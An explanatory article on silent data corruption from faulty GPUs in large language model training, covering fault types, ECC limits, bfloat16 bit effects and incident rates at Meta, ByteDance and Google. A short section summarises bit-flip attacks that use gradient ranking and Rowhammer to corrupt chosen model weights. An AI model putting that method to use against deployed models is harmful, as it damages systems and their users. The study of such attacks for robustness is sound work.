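# Silent data corruption in AI training and what it shows about bit-flip attacks

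## What are silent data corruption and bit-flip attacks?

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result from computer hardware that comes with no error signal. In an example from a Google support page, a processor adds 1 and 1, gets 3, and the program carries on with the 3. *Computing’s Hidden Menace* (Parthasarathy, 2024) lists the causes as manufacturing defects, ageing components and environmental factors (radiation is the classic one). Such errors are rare on any single machine, but training a large language model takes thousands of processors, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), running together for weeks or months. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate that an SDC event hit the training of its Gemini models every week or two.

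A bit flip changes a stored or computed 0 to a 1, or the reverse. In a bit-flip attack, someone deliberately flips chosen bits in a model. Faulty chips also produce wrong bits, but by accident, so their record may be evidence about attacks. Models might survive deliberate corruption if training runs survive the accidental kind, or an attacker might need very little skill if a single bad chip can wreck a run. Whether either inference holds depends on what goes wrong in each case and where.

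### Silent errors, detected errors and crashes

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes four outcomes of a hardware fault, as classified by the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware. A benign fault leaves the program's output unchanged, for example through masking, where later computation absorbs the error. In a corrected error, protective circuitry finds and repairs the wrong bits. In a detected unrecoverable error, the circuitry reports the error but cannot repair it. In silent data corruption, the output is wrong and no detector has fired.

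A crash, where the program stops, is different again. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SDCs in the Wild*, a study of ByteDance's training clusters, that with crashes and detected errors, engineers at least know straight away that something has happened.

Hardware doesn't report a silent error when it happens, but the error can still cause a visible failure later. Zheng and colleagues describe a silent error that corrupted the record of how much data each part of a model should receive. The program kept running until a later operation failed with a message about mismatched array sizes. This looked like a software bug to engineers, but the code where the program crashed was correct.

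Papers differ on whether a NaN counts as silent data corruption (SDC). NaN, "not a number", is the value a computer stores for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. In *ML Accelerator Reliability*, Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues (2025) sort the effects of a fault on training into "nothing happens", "crash" and "SDC", and they put runs that produce an infinity or a NaN under "crash". Tung and colleagues count a NaN from a faulty circuit as SDC. This fits the definition better because the hardware miscalculated without flagging an error, even if software can easily spot the result.

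### Three kinds of fault

Several kinds of fault can cause SDC. A transient fault is a one-off disturbance in healthy hardware, such as a particle striking the chip and changing a bit. The chip works normally afterwards. A permanent fault is a defect that is always there, such as a wire in the circuit stuck at 0 whatever the input. Even this does not make every result wrong, because the stuck wire gives the right answer when the correct bit is 0. As an example of a cause, Deutsch and colleagues give electromigration, in which electric current gradually displaces the metal of a connection.

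Intermittent faults lie between these two. The defect stays in the chip but causes errors only under some conditions. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) explains that a partly degraded transistor or connection slows a signal slightly. At most settings the signal still arrives before the circuit reads it, but at certain voltages or clock speeds it arrives too late and the circuit reads the wrong value. The same chip can therefore pass a test and later corrupt a training job. Among cloud machines that had failed screening for SDC, Ma and colleagues confirmed that some had been healthy at first and began to fail only after use in training. A GPU is defective if engineers have confirmed that it repeatedly produces silent errors, whether its fault is intermittent or permanent.

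Studies define these terms differently. Tyagi and colleagues treat intermittent faults as a subclass of permanent ones, because the underlying damage does not go away. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, describe them as transient errors that can recur under particular conditions. Meta (2025), in an account of its own hardware, classifies load-dependent faults as "transient", although most of those would be intermittent by the definitions above.

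### What error-correcting codes cover

The standard protection against bit flips is the error-correcting code (ECC). When hardware writes data to memory, it also stores a few extra bits computed from that data. It then checks that the data and the extra bits still agree when it reads them back. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, the most common codes can repair one flipped bit and detect, but not repair, two. Three or more flips in the same group of protected bits can go undetected.

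ECC protects data between being written to memory and being read back, but it doesn't catch arithmetic errors. If a multiplier produces the wrong product, the memory computes its extra bits from that wrong product, so the two still match when the data is read. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) names both gaps in ECC's protection, multi-bit memory flips and errors in computation, as threats to model quality. Computation errors seem to be the ones that matter at ByteDance, where Zheng and colleagues report that ECC protected both CPU and GPU memory and that memory was not the source of their SDCs.

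A brute-force way to protect against arithmetic errors is to do the arithmetic more than once. According to Tung and colleagues, detecting an error by comparing results takes twice the hardware work, and correcting it by majority vote takes three times. For a computation that already occupies thousands of GPUs, that is a lot of extra work to guard against a rare event.

### One step of training

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, its weights. Training starts from weights that produce nonsense and nudges them, over many thousands of steps, towards better predictions of the next piece of text. In large runs there are several copies of the model, the data-parallel replicas, and each works on a different share of the data. (One replica may itself spread over many GPUs.)

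Each training step begins with the forward pass. A replica combines its batch of text, encoded as numbers, with the weights of the first layer, passes the result to the second layer, and so on to the last. These intermediate results are called activations. The program then compares the predictions with the real text and reduces the difference to a single number, the loss. A sudden rise in the loss is called a loss spike.

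Then comes the backward pass, which runs through the layers in reverse and uses the activations to compute a gradient for every weight: how much, and in which direction, the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The replicas have worked on different data and so have different gradients, which they average. With $R$ replicas,

$$g = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} g_r .$$

All replicas now apply this same $g$. With 1,000 replicas, averaging shrinks an error in one replica's gradient a thousandfold. That is enough if the error was modest, but it doesn't help if the error was astronomically large or a NaN (the average of anything with a NaN is a NaN). Averaging also spreads whatever error remains to every healthy replica. As Meta puts it, machines exchange the corrupted values "as true values", and afterwards all the copies agree with one another even though they are all slightly wrong.

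Last comes the optimizer update. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, it computes

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $w$ is the weight, $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The averages $m$ and $v$ are the optimizer state. Every so often the program also saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and optimizer state from which the run can restart. A checkpoint saved after an unnoticed error contains the effects of the error.

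The table shows where all this is stored. The sizes come from *SlideDP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and are for training that mixes 16-bit and 32-bit numbers.

| Data | Format | Bytes per weight | Where | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 16-bit | varies with batch and text length | GPU memory | from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them |
| Gradients | 16-bit | 2 | GPU memory | until the update in the same step |
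| Working weights | 16-bit | 2 | GPU memory | until the update replaces them |
| Master weights | 32-bit | 4 | GPU or CPU memory | the whole run, with a small change each step |
| Adam averages | 32-bit | 8 | GPU or CPU memory | the whole run, with old gradients fading out |
| Checkpoint | mostly 32-bit | varies | disk | until someone deletes it |

That makes 16 bytes per weight before activations, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. The weights appear twice because the program computes with a compact working copy and applies updates to a more precise master copy. A flip in a master weight persists, while a flip in a working weight corrupts that step's computations and then the update overwrites the weight from the master copy.

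Tyagi and colleagues distinguish errors in activations, which training discards after use, from errors in weight gradients, which go straight into the model. A wrong activation can still have a lasting effect, because the backward pass uses it to compute gradients before it is discarded. In the optimizer state, the effect of a bad gradient fades at a predictable rate. With the settings Altenbernd and colleagues used, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, its contribution to $m$ falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 further steps, while its contribution to $v$ takes about 4,600. Because $v$ is in the denominator of the weight update, one enormous gradient can leave a weight almost frozen long after the fault has gone.

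### How much one bit matters

The size of the damage depends heavily on which bit flips, and the reason lies in the number format. Much of modern training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format from Google's AI research group. It has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. Writing $s$, $e$ and $f$ for the whole numbers that these three groups of bits spell out, the value is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{128}\right)$$

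for $e$ from 1 to 254. The two ends of the range have special meanings. An $e$ of 0 is for zero and extremely small numbers, and an $e$ of 255 (all eight exponent bits set to 1) means infinity if $f$ is 0 and NaN if it is anything else. *What is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020) puts the precision at about three decimal digits, which is coarse, but the exponent is as wide as that of an ordinary 32-bit number and so the range is nearly the same. The coarseness explains the separate master weights. Just above 0.5 the next bfloat16 number is about 0.504, so an update of 0.0001 would vanish in rounding.

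The number 0.5 has $s=0$, $e=126$ and $f=0$. Here is what single flips do to it, with 1.5 for comparison:

| Start | Bit that flips | Bits afterwards (sign, exponent, fraction) | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | 0.50390625 |
| 0.5 | highest fraction bit | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | sign bit | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
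| 0.5 | lowest exponent bit | 0 01111111 0000000 | 1 |
| 0.5 | highest exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 1.5 | highest exponent bit | 0 11111111 1000000 | NaN |

Flipping a fraction bit never changes an ordinary number by more than half its size, and flipping the lowest one changes it by less than 1%. The highest exponent bit is 0 in ordinary numbers smaller than 1 in size, which include most weights in a typical network, and flipping it multiplies the number by $2^{128}$. In numbers of 2 and above, that bit is 1, and flipping it shrinks the number to almost zero.

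One flip produces the NaN in the last row only because 1.5 already has seven of its eight exponent bits set. Tung and colleagues note that a typical value is many flips away from an exponent of all ones. The value 0.01, for instance, is four flips away.

### Bit-flip attacks

In a bit-flip attack, a person deliberately changes bits, usually in a model's stored weights, to change what the model does. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) introduced the term for neural networks in *Bit-Flip Attack*. They assumed that the attacker can flip bits in the memory chips that hold the weights using Rowhammer, a technique in which a program repeatedly accesses certain memory locations until the electrical stress disturbs data in neighbouring ones. Their own contribution was a method for finding the fewest flips that do the most damage. It uses gradients, which training uses to reduce a model's errors, to rank the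 bits by how much harm a flip would do, then tries out the best candidates and repeats. Thirteen flips chosen this way made an image classifier nearly useless, while a hundred random flips barely affected it.

A chosen flip is one whose location an attacker selected for its effect, and a random flip is one whose location nobody selected. Natural corruption fits neither definition exactly, because nobody selects where it occurs but the errors are far from evenly spread over a model's bits. A defective circuit repeatedly corrupts the operations that pass through it. Experiments that flip bits uniformly at random are therefore a simplified imitation of a defective chip.

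Both SDC and bit-flip attacks put wrong bits into a model's computation. In SDC, which bits are wrong depends on a hardware defect and the data that happen to pass through it, whereas an attacker chooses bits to achieve a goal. The silent errors at ByteDance came from computation, so they would appear first in activations and gradients. Attackers instead target stored weights, which ECC may protect. A defective GPU can also keep producing errors for as long as it stays in service, while Rakin and colleagues needed 13 flips among 93 million bits.

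The last difference is how long the wrong bits remain. A wrong activation during training is gone within a step, but its effect on the weights may last, and the hardware defect can produce more wrong activations. A flipped weight in a finished model stays in place until someone rewrites that memory, and every answer until then comes from the altered model.

Each finding about faulty chips has to be compared with bit-flip attacks separately, because the differences between random faults and deliberate attacks matter more for some findings than for others. For example, a model that keeps its accuracy through a hundred random flips could still fail if an attacker flipped the bits that do unusual damage.

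## How often do faulty chips corrupt AI training?

Large companies reported silent data corruption (SDC) in ordinary processors (CPUs) before they reported it in AI training. Tung and colleagues cite reports of the problem at scale in the data centres of Google and Meta in 2021 and Alibaba in 2023. Companies that test their fleets usually count defective devices. Meta puts the historical rate of soft errors (transient bit flips) at one fault per million devices. For SDC in today's AI chips, the rate is about one per thousand devices, according to a summary of Meta's account by ZenML, which keeps a database of AI engineering cases.

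These two rates aren't directly comparable, because a soft error happens once while a defective chip can go on producing errors for months. The figure of one per thousand also needs a period to go with it: one faulty device per thousand in a month would be far worse than one per thousand over five years. For a training run, a more useful measure is incidents per GPU-hour, where a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. (A thousand GPUs running for a day make 24,000 GPU-hours.)

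### Incidents in training runs

Meta published enough about Llama 3, its 2024 language model, to work out such a rate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for firmware upgrades and the like, and the other 419 were unexpected. Tung and colleagues put SDC's share of the unexpected ones at 1.4%, which is six. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* gives the size of the cluster as 16,384 GPUs. If all of them ran for the whole period, that makes

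$$\frac{54 \times 24 \times 16{,}384}{6} \approx 3.5 \text{ million GPU-hours per incident.}$$

Tung and colleagues write that the training used "up to" about 16,000 GPUs, so it may have used fewer, which would make the rate of incidents per GPU higher. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists SDC among "suspected hardware-related issues", so Meta may not have traced all six incidents to a defective GPU.

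The most careful count so far comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks the GPUs' computations while a model trains. Over 35 million GPU-hours of ByteDance's own training jobs, AEGIS found 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. ByteDance could reproduce the error on every one of these GPUs, so none of the incidents looked like a one-off error in healthy hardware.

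Only three of the 18 caused a failure that engineers could see without AEGIS, such as a NaN in the loss. The other 15 don't show that training tolerates wrong bits, whether accidental or deliberate. AEGIS lets engineers stop the damage early by removing the GPU and going back to an earlier checkpoint, and some of those 15 might have become visible if the faulty GPU had stayed in service. They are also a very small sample of possible errors, all caused by faults in 13 GPUs, and nobody picked them to do damage.

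Google's estimate for Gemini, an event every week or two, comes without a cluster size, and so there is no way to turn it into a rate per GPU-hour. It is possible to work backwards, though. At the Llama 3 rate, an event every one to two weeks is what a cluster of roughly 10,000 to 21,000 chips would produce, and at the AEGIS rate a cluster of roughly 6,000 to 12,000. If Google trained on more chips than that, its chips produced fewer detected errors each. (They are also a different kind of chip, Google's own TPUs.)

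Zheng and colleagues cite a much larger number, also from ByteDance, of 6,096 "implicit errors" in its GPU clusters over three months. They give it in the same passage as the Llama 3 and Gemini figures for SDC. Elsewhere in their paper, "implicit" describes a run that continues but behaves wrongly, for example with a loss spike, and they note that software bugs and numerical instability can cause loss spikes too. If the 6,096 errors follow that usage, they include many problems not caused by faulty chips. The AEGIS rate also suggests this, because at that rate it would take about 5.4 million GPUs to produce 6,096 silent corruptions in three months.

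Zheng and colleagues' own totals are far smaller, at 23 defective GPUs and 40 incidents that their diagnosis system handled. Calculating a rate from these totals would require the number of GPUs in the fleet and how long they ran. Adding them to the AEGIS figures could count some machines twice, since both sets come from ByteDance.

### From GPU-hours to days

If there is one incident per $H$ GPU-hours, a cluster of $N$ GPUs will on average have one every $H/N$ hours. The table applies this to the two rates.

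| GPUs running | Average interval at the Llama 3 rate | Average interval at the AEGIS rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (a typical server) | 50 years | 28 years |
| 10,000 | 15 days | 8 days |
| 100,000 | 35 hours | 19 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 hours | 1.9 hours |

Someone with a single server could easily go a whole career without seeing the problem. The last row is more realistic than it looks. Meta's new cluster in Ohio will have roughly a million GPUs at full scale, according to the company's account, *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026). However, the two rates come from clusters of very different size and age, and neither is guaranteed to hold there.

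The averages are also a poor guide to when the next error will come, because errors are concentrated on defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues found that the time between repeat incidents on the same GPU ranged from seconds to days. A cluster might train for months without trouble if it has no defective GPUs, but a single defective GPU might cause several corruptions in an afternoon.

### Why the two rates differ

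The observed rate of silent errors was nearly twice as high at ByteDance as in the Llama 3 run, but with so few events the difference could easily be due to chance. If incidents are independent, the 95% confidence interval is one per 1.6 million to one per 9.6 million GPU-hours for Llama 3, and one per 1.2 million to one per 3.3 million for AEGIS. These intervals overlap, and the true uncertainty is greater still because repeat incidents on one GPU aren't independent.

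The two companies also counted different things. All six of Meta's incidents stopped the training job, whereas 15 of ByteDance's 18 caused no visible failure and would probably have gone uncounted without AEGIS. If we count only the three visible failures, ByteDance had one per 12 million GPU-hours. That reverses the comparison, making silent errors look about three times as frequent at Meta.

Screening also affects how many faulty chips disrupt training. ByteDance puts all its GPUs through strict stress tests before production training, so the 13 that AEGIS caught had already passed those tests. A fleet without such tests would presumably have had more incidents. Of Zheng and colleagues' 23 defective GPUs, 10 failed offline tests that used real training workloads, and the other 13 were discovered only when they disrupted a training job. Counting only disrupted jobs would have missed nearly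 half of the defective GPUs.

The rate varied even within the AEGIS deployment. AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half and 5 in the second. If both halves had the same number of GPU-hours, the rate fell from one incident per 1.3 million GPU-hours to one per 3.5 million. Lei and colleagues attribute the fall to removing faulty GPUs, which makes sense because a removed GPU can't cause another incident. But 18 incidents are weak evidence of a trend. If the underlying rate had been constant, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in ten.

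The AEGIS figures of 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours work out to a little over 3 faulty GPUs per thousand per year, since 35 million GPU-hours is about 4,000 GPUs running for a year. That is the same order of magnitude as the one per thousand in ZenML's summary, but a closer comparison would require knowing what period the summary's figure covers and whether Meta had already removed bad chips.

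### Interruptions

Training jobs stop far more often than chips silently corrupt them, and it's easy to confuse the two rates. Zheng and colleagues write that in Meta's run on 16,000 GPUs hardware failures occurred about every 2.78 hours, with roughly 1.4% of them due to SDC. But 54 days is 1,296 hours, and 1,296 divided by 2.78 is 466, the number of *all* interruptions, including the 47 that Meta had planned. *TrainMover* (2024), which describes a system for keeping training going through such stops, gives a similar figure of 2.7 hours as the run's mean time to failure. Here are the intervals for each way of counting:

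| What stopped the Llama 3 job | Number | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, planned stops included | 466 | 2.8 hours |
| Anything unexpected | 419 | 3.1 hours |
| Confirmed or suspected hardware trouble | about 327 | 4.0 hours |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 9 days |

The third row uses the 78% of unexpected interruptions that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes to hardware. The 1.4% is a share of the 419 unexpected interruptions. Combining it with the 2.78-hour interval would give one silent error every 8.3 days instead of every 9, which is a small difference. But treating 2.78 hours as the interval between silent errors would overstate their frequency almost eightyfold.

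The newest figures, from Prometheus, are also for interruptions. Lee and colleagues report about one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours during training of Muse Wonder, Meta's latest model. Later firmware fixes and other changes raised the interval to more than 54,000 GPU-hours. The same calculation for Llama 3 gives about 46,000, or 51,000 without planned interruptions. By this measure, Prometheus is about as reliable as the Llama 3 cluster was in 2024. Even at one interruption per 54,000 GPU-hours, a million GPUs would have one about every three minutes.

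ServerNews, a Russian technology news site that cites The Register's coverage of the same cluster, reports that Meta began with about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, cut this to about 11 within a year, and is aiming for 2. Eleven a day is about one per 17,000 GPU-hours, a higher rate than the one per 47,000 that Lee and colleagues report. The target of 2 a day is one per 96,000 GPU-hours, which is consistent with the goal of 100,000 that ServerNews reports. The two sources' figures may cover different jobs or periods, but there isn't enough detail to be sure.

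None of these figures gives a rate of silent corruption. ServerNews explains that an interruption is practically any problem that forces the job to stop and return to its last good checkpoint. Unreliable links between GPUs caused some of the interruptions at Prometheus, and Meta responded by monitoring the links continuously and stress-testing them before use. Better links prevent many interruptions, but they don't stop a multiplier from returning wrong products. Using 1.4% of the Prometheus interruptions as an SDC rate would only repeat the Llama 3 share, which comes from older chips with different problems.

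Interruption rates also vary widely within one company. *TrainMover* cites a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for a 1,024-GPU job at Meta, or about 8,000 GPU-hours per failure, which is less than a fifth of the Llama 3 figure.

### Errors that nobody counted

All these counts leave out silent errors that nobody detected. To find errors that AEGIS had missed, Lei and colleagues investigated unexplained crashes and periodically reran whole training tasks to check whether the losses matched. They found one more faulty GPU, which had corrupted a part of the model that AEGIS didn't check. Another GPU set off six warnings in a month, but offline diagnostic tools could not reproduce a fault. The total is 14 confirmed faulty GPUs and one strongly suspected.

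The repeated runs otherwise agreed, which is some evidence that AEGIS missed few errors. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an intermittent fault may not recur during a test. AEGIS also applies some checks to only a small sample of computations to keep the average slowdown at 0.86%. Lei and colleagues say they cannot completely rule out undetected errors.

Meta's count for Llama 3 may also miss some cases because engineers had to decide what caused each interruption. For instance, an engineer could reasonably have attributed ByteDance's mismatched array sizes to a software bug. A GPU that silently corrupts data may also fail in an obvious way later. Tom's Hardware lists 148 Llama 3 interruptions under "faulty GPU" and only six under silent data corruption, but some of the faulty GPUs may have been giving wrong answers before they failed.

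## How does a silently faulty chip behave?

A silently faulty GPU computes correctly most of the time. It makes errors only in certain operations, often only with certain input values, and even then not every time. This pattern results from what is physically wrong with the chip.

### Where the defects come from

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) write in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that engineers in the early 2010s worried mainly about wrong bits caused by radiation, unstable supply voltage and ageing circuits. The researchers now point to test escapes, which are chips with manufacturing defects that factory tests miss. In Google's data centres, where they did this work, about 5,000 chips per million are test escapes, compared with the 100 to 500 that the industry expects. About 1,000 chips per million cause silent errors, the same rate as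 in ZenML's summary of Meta's account.

Factory tests miss these chips partly because manufacturers often consider it impractical to test each chip for more than several minutes, and many of the missed defects may be intermittent. A slightly slow connection, for example, causes an error only when the data happen to send a signal along it, so the same defect can corrupt one calculation but not the next. Tyagi and colleagues explain that such errors are more likely when a chip runs close to its electrical limits, because signals then have less time to spare.

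Other defects appear only after a chip has gone into service. *ITHICA* (2026), a paper on catching defective processors, separates early-life failures from ageing. In an early-life failure, a weak chip passes its tests and then goes wrong within weeks or months. Ageing is the gradual wear of transistors that were sound to begin with, and designers leave some margin in voltage and speed to absorb it. (Design bugs are a separate problem, because they affect most or all of the chips in a batch.)

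There is little evidence on which of these causes matters most. According to Mitra and colleagues, Google returns fewer than 10% of its defective chips to the manufacturers, choosing those that look worth analysing. The manufacturers could not reproduce any fault in 36% of the returned chips. Another 29% failed tests that they had previously passed, which suggests early-life failure, and 28% had defects that the manufacturers' tests did not cover. The remaining 7% were damaged on the way.

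### ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs

Zheng and colleagues give the most detailed description of silently faulty chips in AI training, based on 23 defective GPUs they collected at ByteDance. Tests before deployment caught 25% of the confirmed cases. Another 25% surfaced in the first two months of use, 10% within six months and 40% around one year. If these percentages refer to the 23 GPUs, they are roughly six, six, two and nine GPUs.

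Zheng and colleagues conclude that the cause is wear rather than faulty manufacturing. The GPU vendor's analysis suggests that long periods of intense computation put electrical stress on the circuits and gradually change their resistance. A GPU's error rate typically rose once the errors had begun, which fits this explanation.

The dates are weaker evidence because they record when someone first detected an error. A GPU that fails once in many millions of operations could be defective when it leaves the factory and still go unnoticed for a year. Mitra and colleagues also doubt that end-of-life ageing explains early failures, because these happen long before a chip is expected to wear out. Both views could be right if manufacturing leaves a weak spot and heavy use makes it worse.

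Ordinary processors have a similar spread. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in Processors for Mitigating its Effects*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked at how old 80 faulty CPUs at Alibaba were when tests caught them. About 94% of the faults that appeared after deployment did so within three years. But Alibaba's processors also do most of their work in those years, so the figure can't be used to separate the effects of age and use.

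#### Which operations fail

GPU software consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Zheng and colleagues list the kernel in which each GPU's error first appeared. Their percentages work out to four GPUs for matrix multiplication, four for a kernel that serves "mixture-of-experts" layers (which send each piece of text through only part of the model) and three for FlashAttention, a fast way for a model to relate the words in a text to one another. Six other kernels had two GPUs each, including one that just computes averages. Protecting only matrix multiplication would therefore miss many of the faults.

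Zheng and colleagues then examined four GPUs that failed at matrix multiplication, and repeated the operation in different number formats. One GPU was wrong only in 32-bit arithmetic and another only in 64-bit. The other two were wrong in both, and in two further formats. All four gave correct results in bfloat16 and the other common 16-bit format, which are used for much of the computation in training. Zheng and colleagues think the likely reason is that high-precision arithmetic needs larger and more complex circuits, which have more places for a defect. With only four GPUs, the pattern could easily be chance.

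#### How input values matter

The same team repeatedly ran matrix multiplications on three defective GPUs, using inputs from different parts of the range from −10 to 10. In 32-bit arithmetic, two of the GPUs made errors across the whole range, while the third made errors only within certain bands. In 64-bit arithmetic, one GPU was wrong every time and another less than 1% of the time.

The errors also differed greatly in size. On the GPU that failed only within certain bands, the average error was below 0.001, small enough for later steps to absorb. On another GPU, the average was on the order of 10,000.

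#### How often the errors recur

Zheng and colleagues measured how often each GPU failed by replaying the workload that had first triggered the alarm and counting the replays in which any tensor (an array of numbers) came out wrong. The rate ranged from 100% down to 0.000001%, or one replay in 100 million. At one second per replay, a single GPU would need about three years to run 100 million, so the replayed workload was presumably tiny for the GPUs that failed least often.

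Google measured errors per hour rather than per replay. Mitra and colleagues added checks to thousands of training jobs on AI accelerators they knew were defective. The median chip gave about one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checked computation. Radiation would upset a healthy chip far less often.

#### What the monitoring missed

These errors left almost no trace in the machines' monitoring. Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between silent errors and ECC error counts, and the clock speeds, temperatures and hardware error reports looked the same as on healthy GPUs. The only visible symptom was that the GPU that got every 64-bit multiplication wrong also took 50 times as long as normal.

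Temperature can matter even when readings are normal. Wang and colleagues found that some faulty CPUs failed only under particular conditions, such as certain temperatures, and a chip can reach such a temperature without overheating.

Monitoring a faulty GPU could also change how it behaved. When Zheng and colleagues added code to record intermediate results, two of the GPUs made fewer errors, probably because the extra work changed the timing. The code also introduced new problems, including NaNs that had not occurred in the original run.

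### Individual faults

In the AEGIS study, also at ByteDance, Lei and colleagues examined eight faulty machines and traced some of the cases in more detail. Seven of the machines had faults in computation and one had a fault in memory.

One GPU spoiled just one of 50 identical training runs of nanoGPT, a small language model. Lei and colleagues traced the problem to a matrix multiplication and ran it about 920,000 times. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU sometimes returned one of three wrong answers: a number close to zero, a large number with the opposite sign, or infinity. When they rescaled the inputs, the errors occurred only within certain ranges.

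Flipping only the highest exponent bit in the correct answer would produce a number close to zero, not the infinity. In bfloat16 or ordinary 32-bit format, the correct answer has three of its eight exponent bits set to 1 and infinity has all eight, so at least five bits would have to flip together. It seems more likely that a number went wrong earlier in the calculation and the error grew from there.

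Lei and colleagues estimate this GPU's error rate at 2 × 10⁻⁹ but don't say what they divided by. They may have used the number of individual values or arithmetic operations in all the replays. They cannot have used the number of replays, because even three errors in 920,000 replays would give a rate above 3 × 10⁻⁶, over a thousand times higher than their estimate.

On another GPU, the wrong values in a 768-by-2,048 result matrix came mostly in groups of four neighbours, which recurred at regular intervals in both directions. Lei and colleagues added an instruction to identify which execution unit (a block of arithmetic circuitry) computed each wrong value, and it was always unit 94. Only that unit's matrix circuit was at fault, since its general-purpose circuits gave correct results on the same inputs. One of the failing instructions multiplies bfloat16 numbers, so a faulty chip can corrupt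 results in that format too, even though Zheng and colleagues' four GPUs gave correct bfloat16 results.

The memory fault was much closer to a textbook bit flip. The program saved a 32-bit number in GPU memory during the forward pass, and when it read the number back in the backward pass, one bit had changed. ECC is supposed to repair this kind of error, but it did not react, and Lei and colleagues suspect that ECC itself had failed. This case is an exception to Zheng and colleagues' finding that memory was not the source of ByteDance's silent errors.

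Restarting a faulty GPU can also hide the problem for a while. After a diagnostic tool found a memory fault in one GPU, Lei and colleagues rebooted it, and it passed every offline test. A month later, the silent errors returned and the tool reported the same fault again. Lei and colleagues class such faults as permanent.

### Error patterns in a simulated GPU

Twenty-odd defective GPUs are too few for reliable statistics on which bits go wrong, so Tung and colleagues simulated the faults. They modelled two processor blocks of a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates. In this model they fixed one point in the circuit at a time at 0 or 1, ran 63 small test programs that did additions and multiplications in various number formats, and compared the output with that of a fault-free chip. The work took more than three million simulator-hours.

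About 25,000 combinations of program and fault ended in silent corruption, and 28,000 ended in a hang or a detected error. In other words, nearly half of the faults that had any effect were silent. Tung and colleagues sorted the roughly 600 million wrong values into types:

| Type of wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero in every bit | 50.68% |
| Ordinary but incorrect number | 48.31% |
| Plus infinity | 0.49% |
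| NaN | 0.39% |
| Minus infinity | 0.13% |

The large share of zeros comes mainly from faults in the control circuits, which schedule the GPU's work. Such a fault can prevent a computation from running. Each simulation started with the output memory full of zeros, so a skipped computation left zeros there. In real training, that memory may hold numbers from earlier work, and the same fault could leave those instead.

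The percentages are also shares of wrong values, not of faults, so a few control faults can affect them more than many arithmetic faults do. A single control fault often corrupted 20% to 75% of a processor block's output, while a fault in the arithmetic circuits usually corrupted much less.

Fewer than 40% of the ordinary incorrect numbers differed from the correct value in only one bit. The lowest bits flipped most often and the exponent bits least often. Tung and colleagues cite a higher single-bit share for CPUs, 72% to 98%, but that range comes from the Alibaba study and covers only flips that kept recurring at the same positions. Wang and colleagues note that errors spanning several bits are more common among the cases they left out, which makes the contrast with CPUs less clear.

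The simulated errors also recurred at regular intervals, like those from execution unit 94. They repeated every 2, 4, 8 or 16 positions, depending on the circuit and the number format. A GPU runs parallel threads in groups of 32, and one circuit may serve the same positions in every group.

Tyagi and colleagues found similar structure when they simulated faults in Nvidia's H100 GPU. One stuck bit in a matrix unit produced 3-by-3 patches of wrong values, all with the same bit flipped. A fault in the cache, a small fast memory on the chip, corrupted an entire row of a matrix. A fault in a general-purpose arithmetic unit left most results correct but made a few very far off.

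Both simulations modeled defects as stuck circuits, an approach that Mitra and colleagues call "grossly inaccurate". Tung and colleagues concede that more accurate models exist, but commercial simulation software generally doesn't support them. They argue that errors from a slow or short-circuited connection would pass through the same circuits and so leave similar patterns. This is a reasonable argument about which bits and positions go wrong, but not about how often they do, because a permanently stuck circuit can't reproduce a fault that comes and goes with voltage or temperature.

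### Is a single random bit flip a fair model?

Many experiments imitate hardware faults by flipping one bit at random. This is a fair model of a particle strike, or of the memory error that ECC missed at ByteDance, but a poor model of a defective arithmetic circuit.

A random bit flip probably overstates how wrong any one value from a faulty chip is. It hits the exponent a quarter of the time in a standard 32-bit floating-point number, which has 8 exponent bits, and half the time in bfloat16. The simulated faults affected exponent bits least, so they would produce enormous numbers less often. Real flips can also be very predictable. In one test on a faulty Alibaba CPU, every error flipped the lowest bit.

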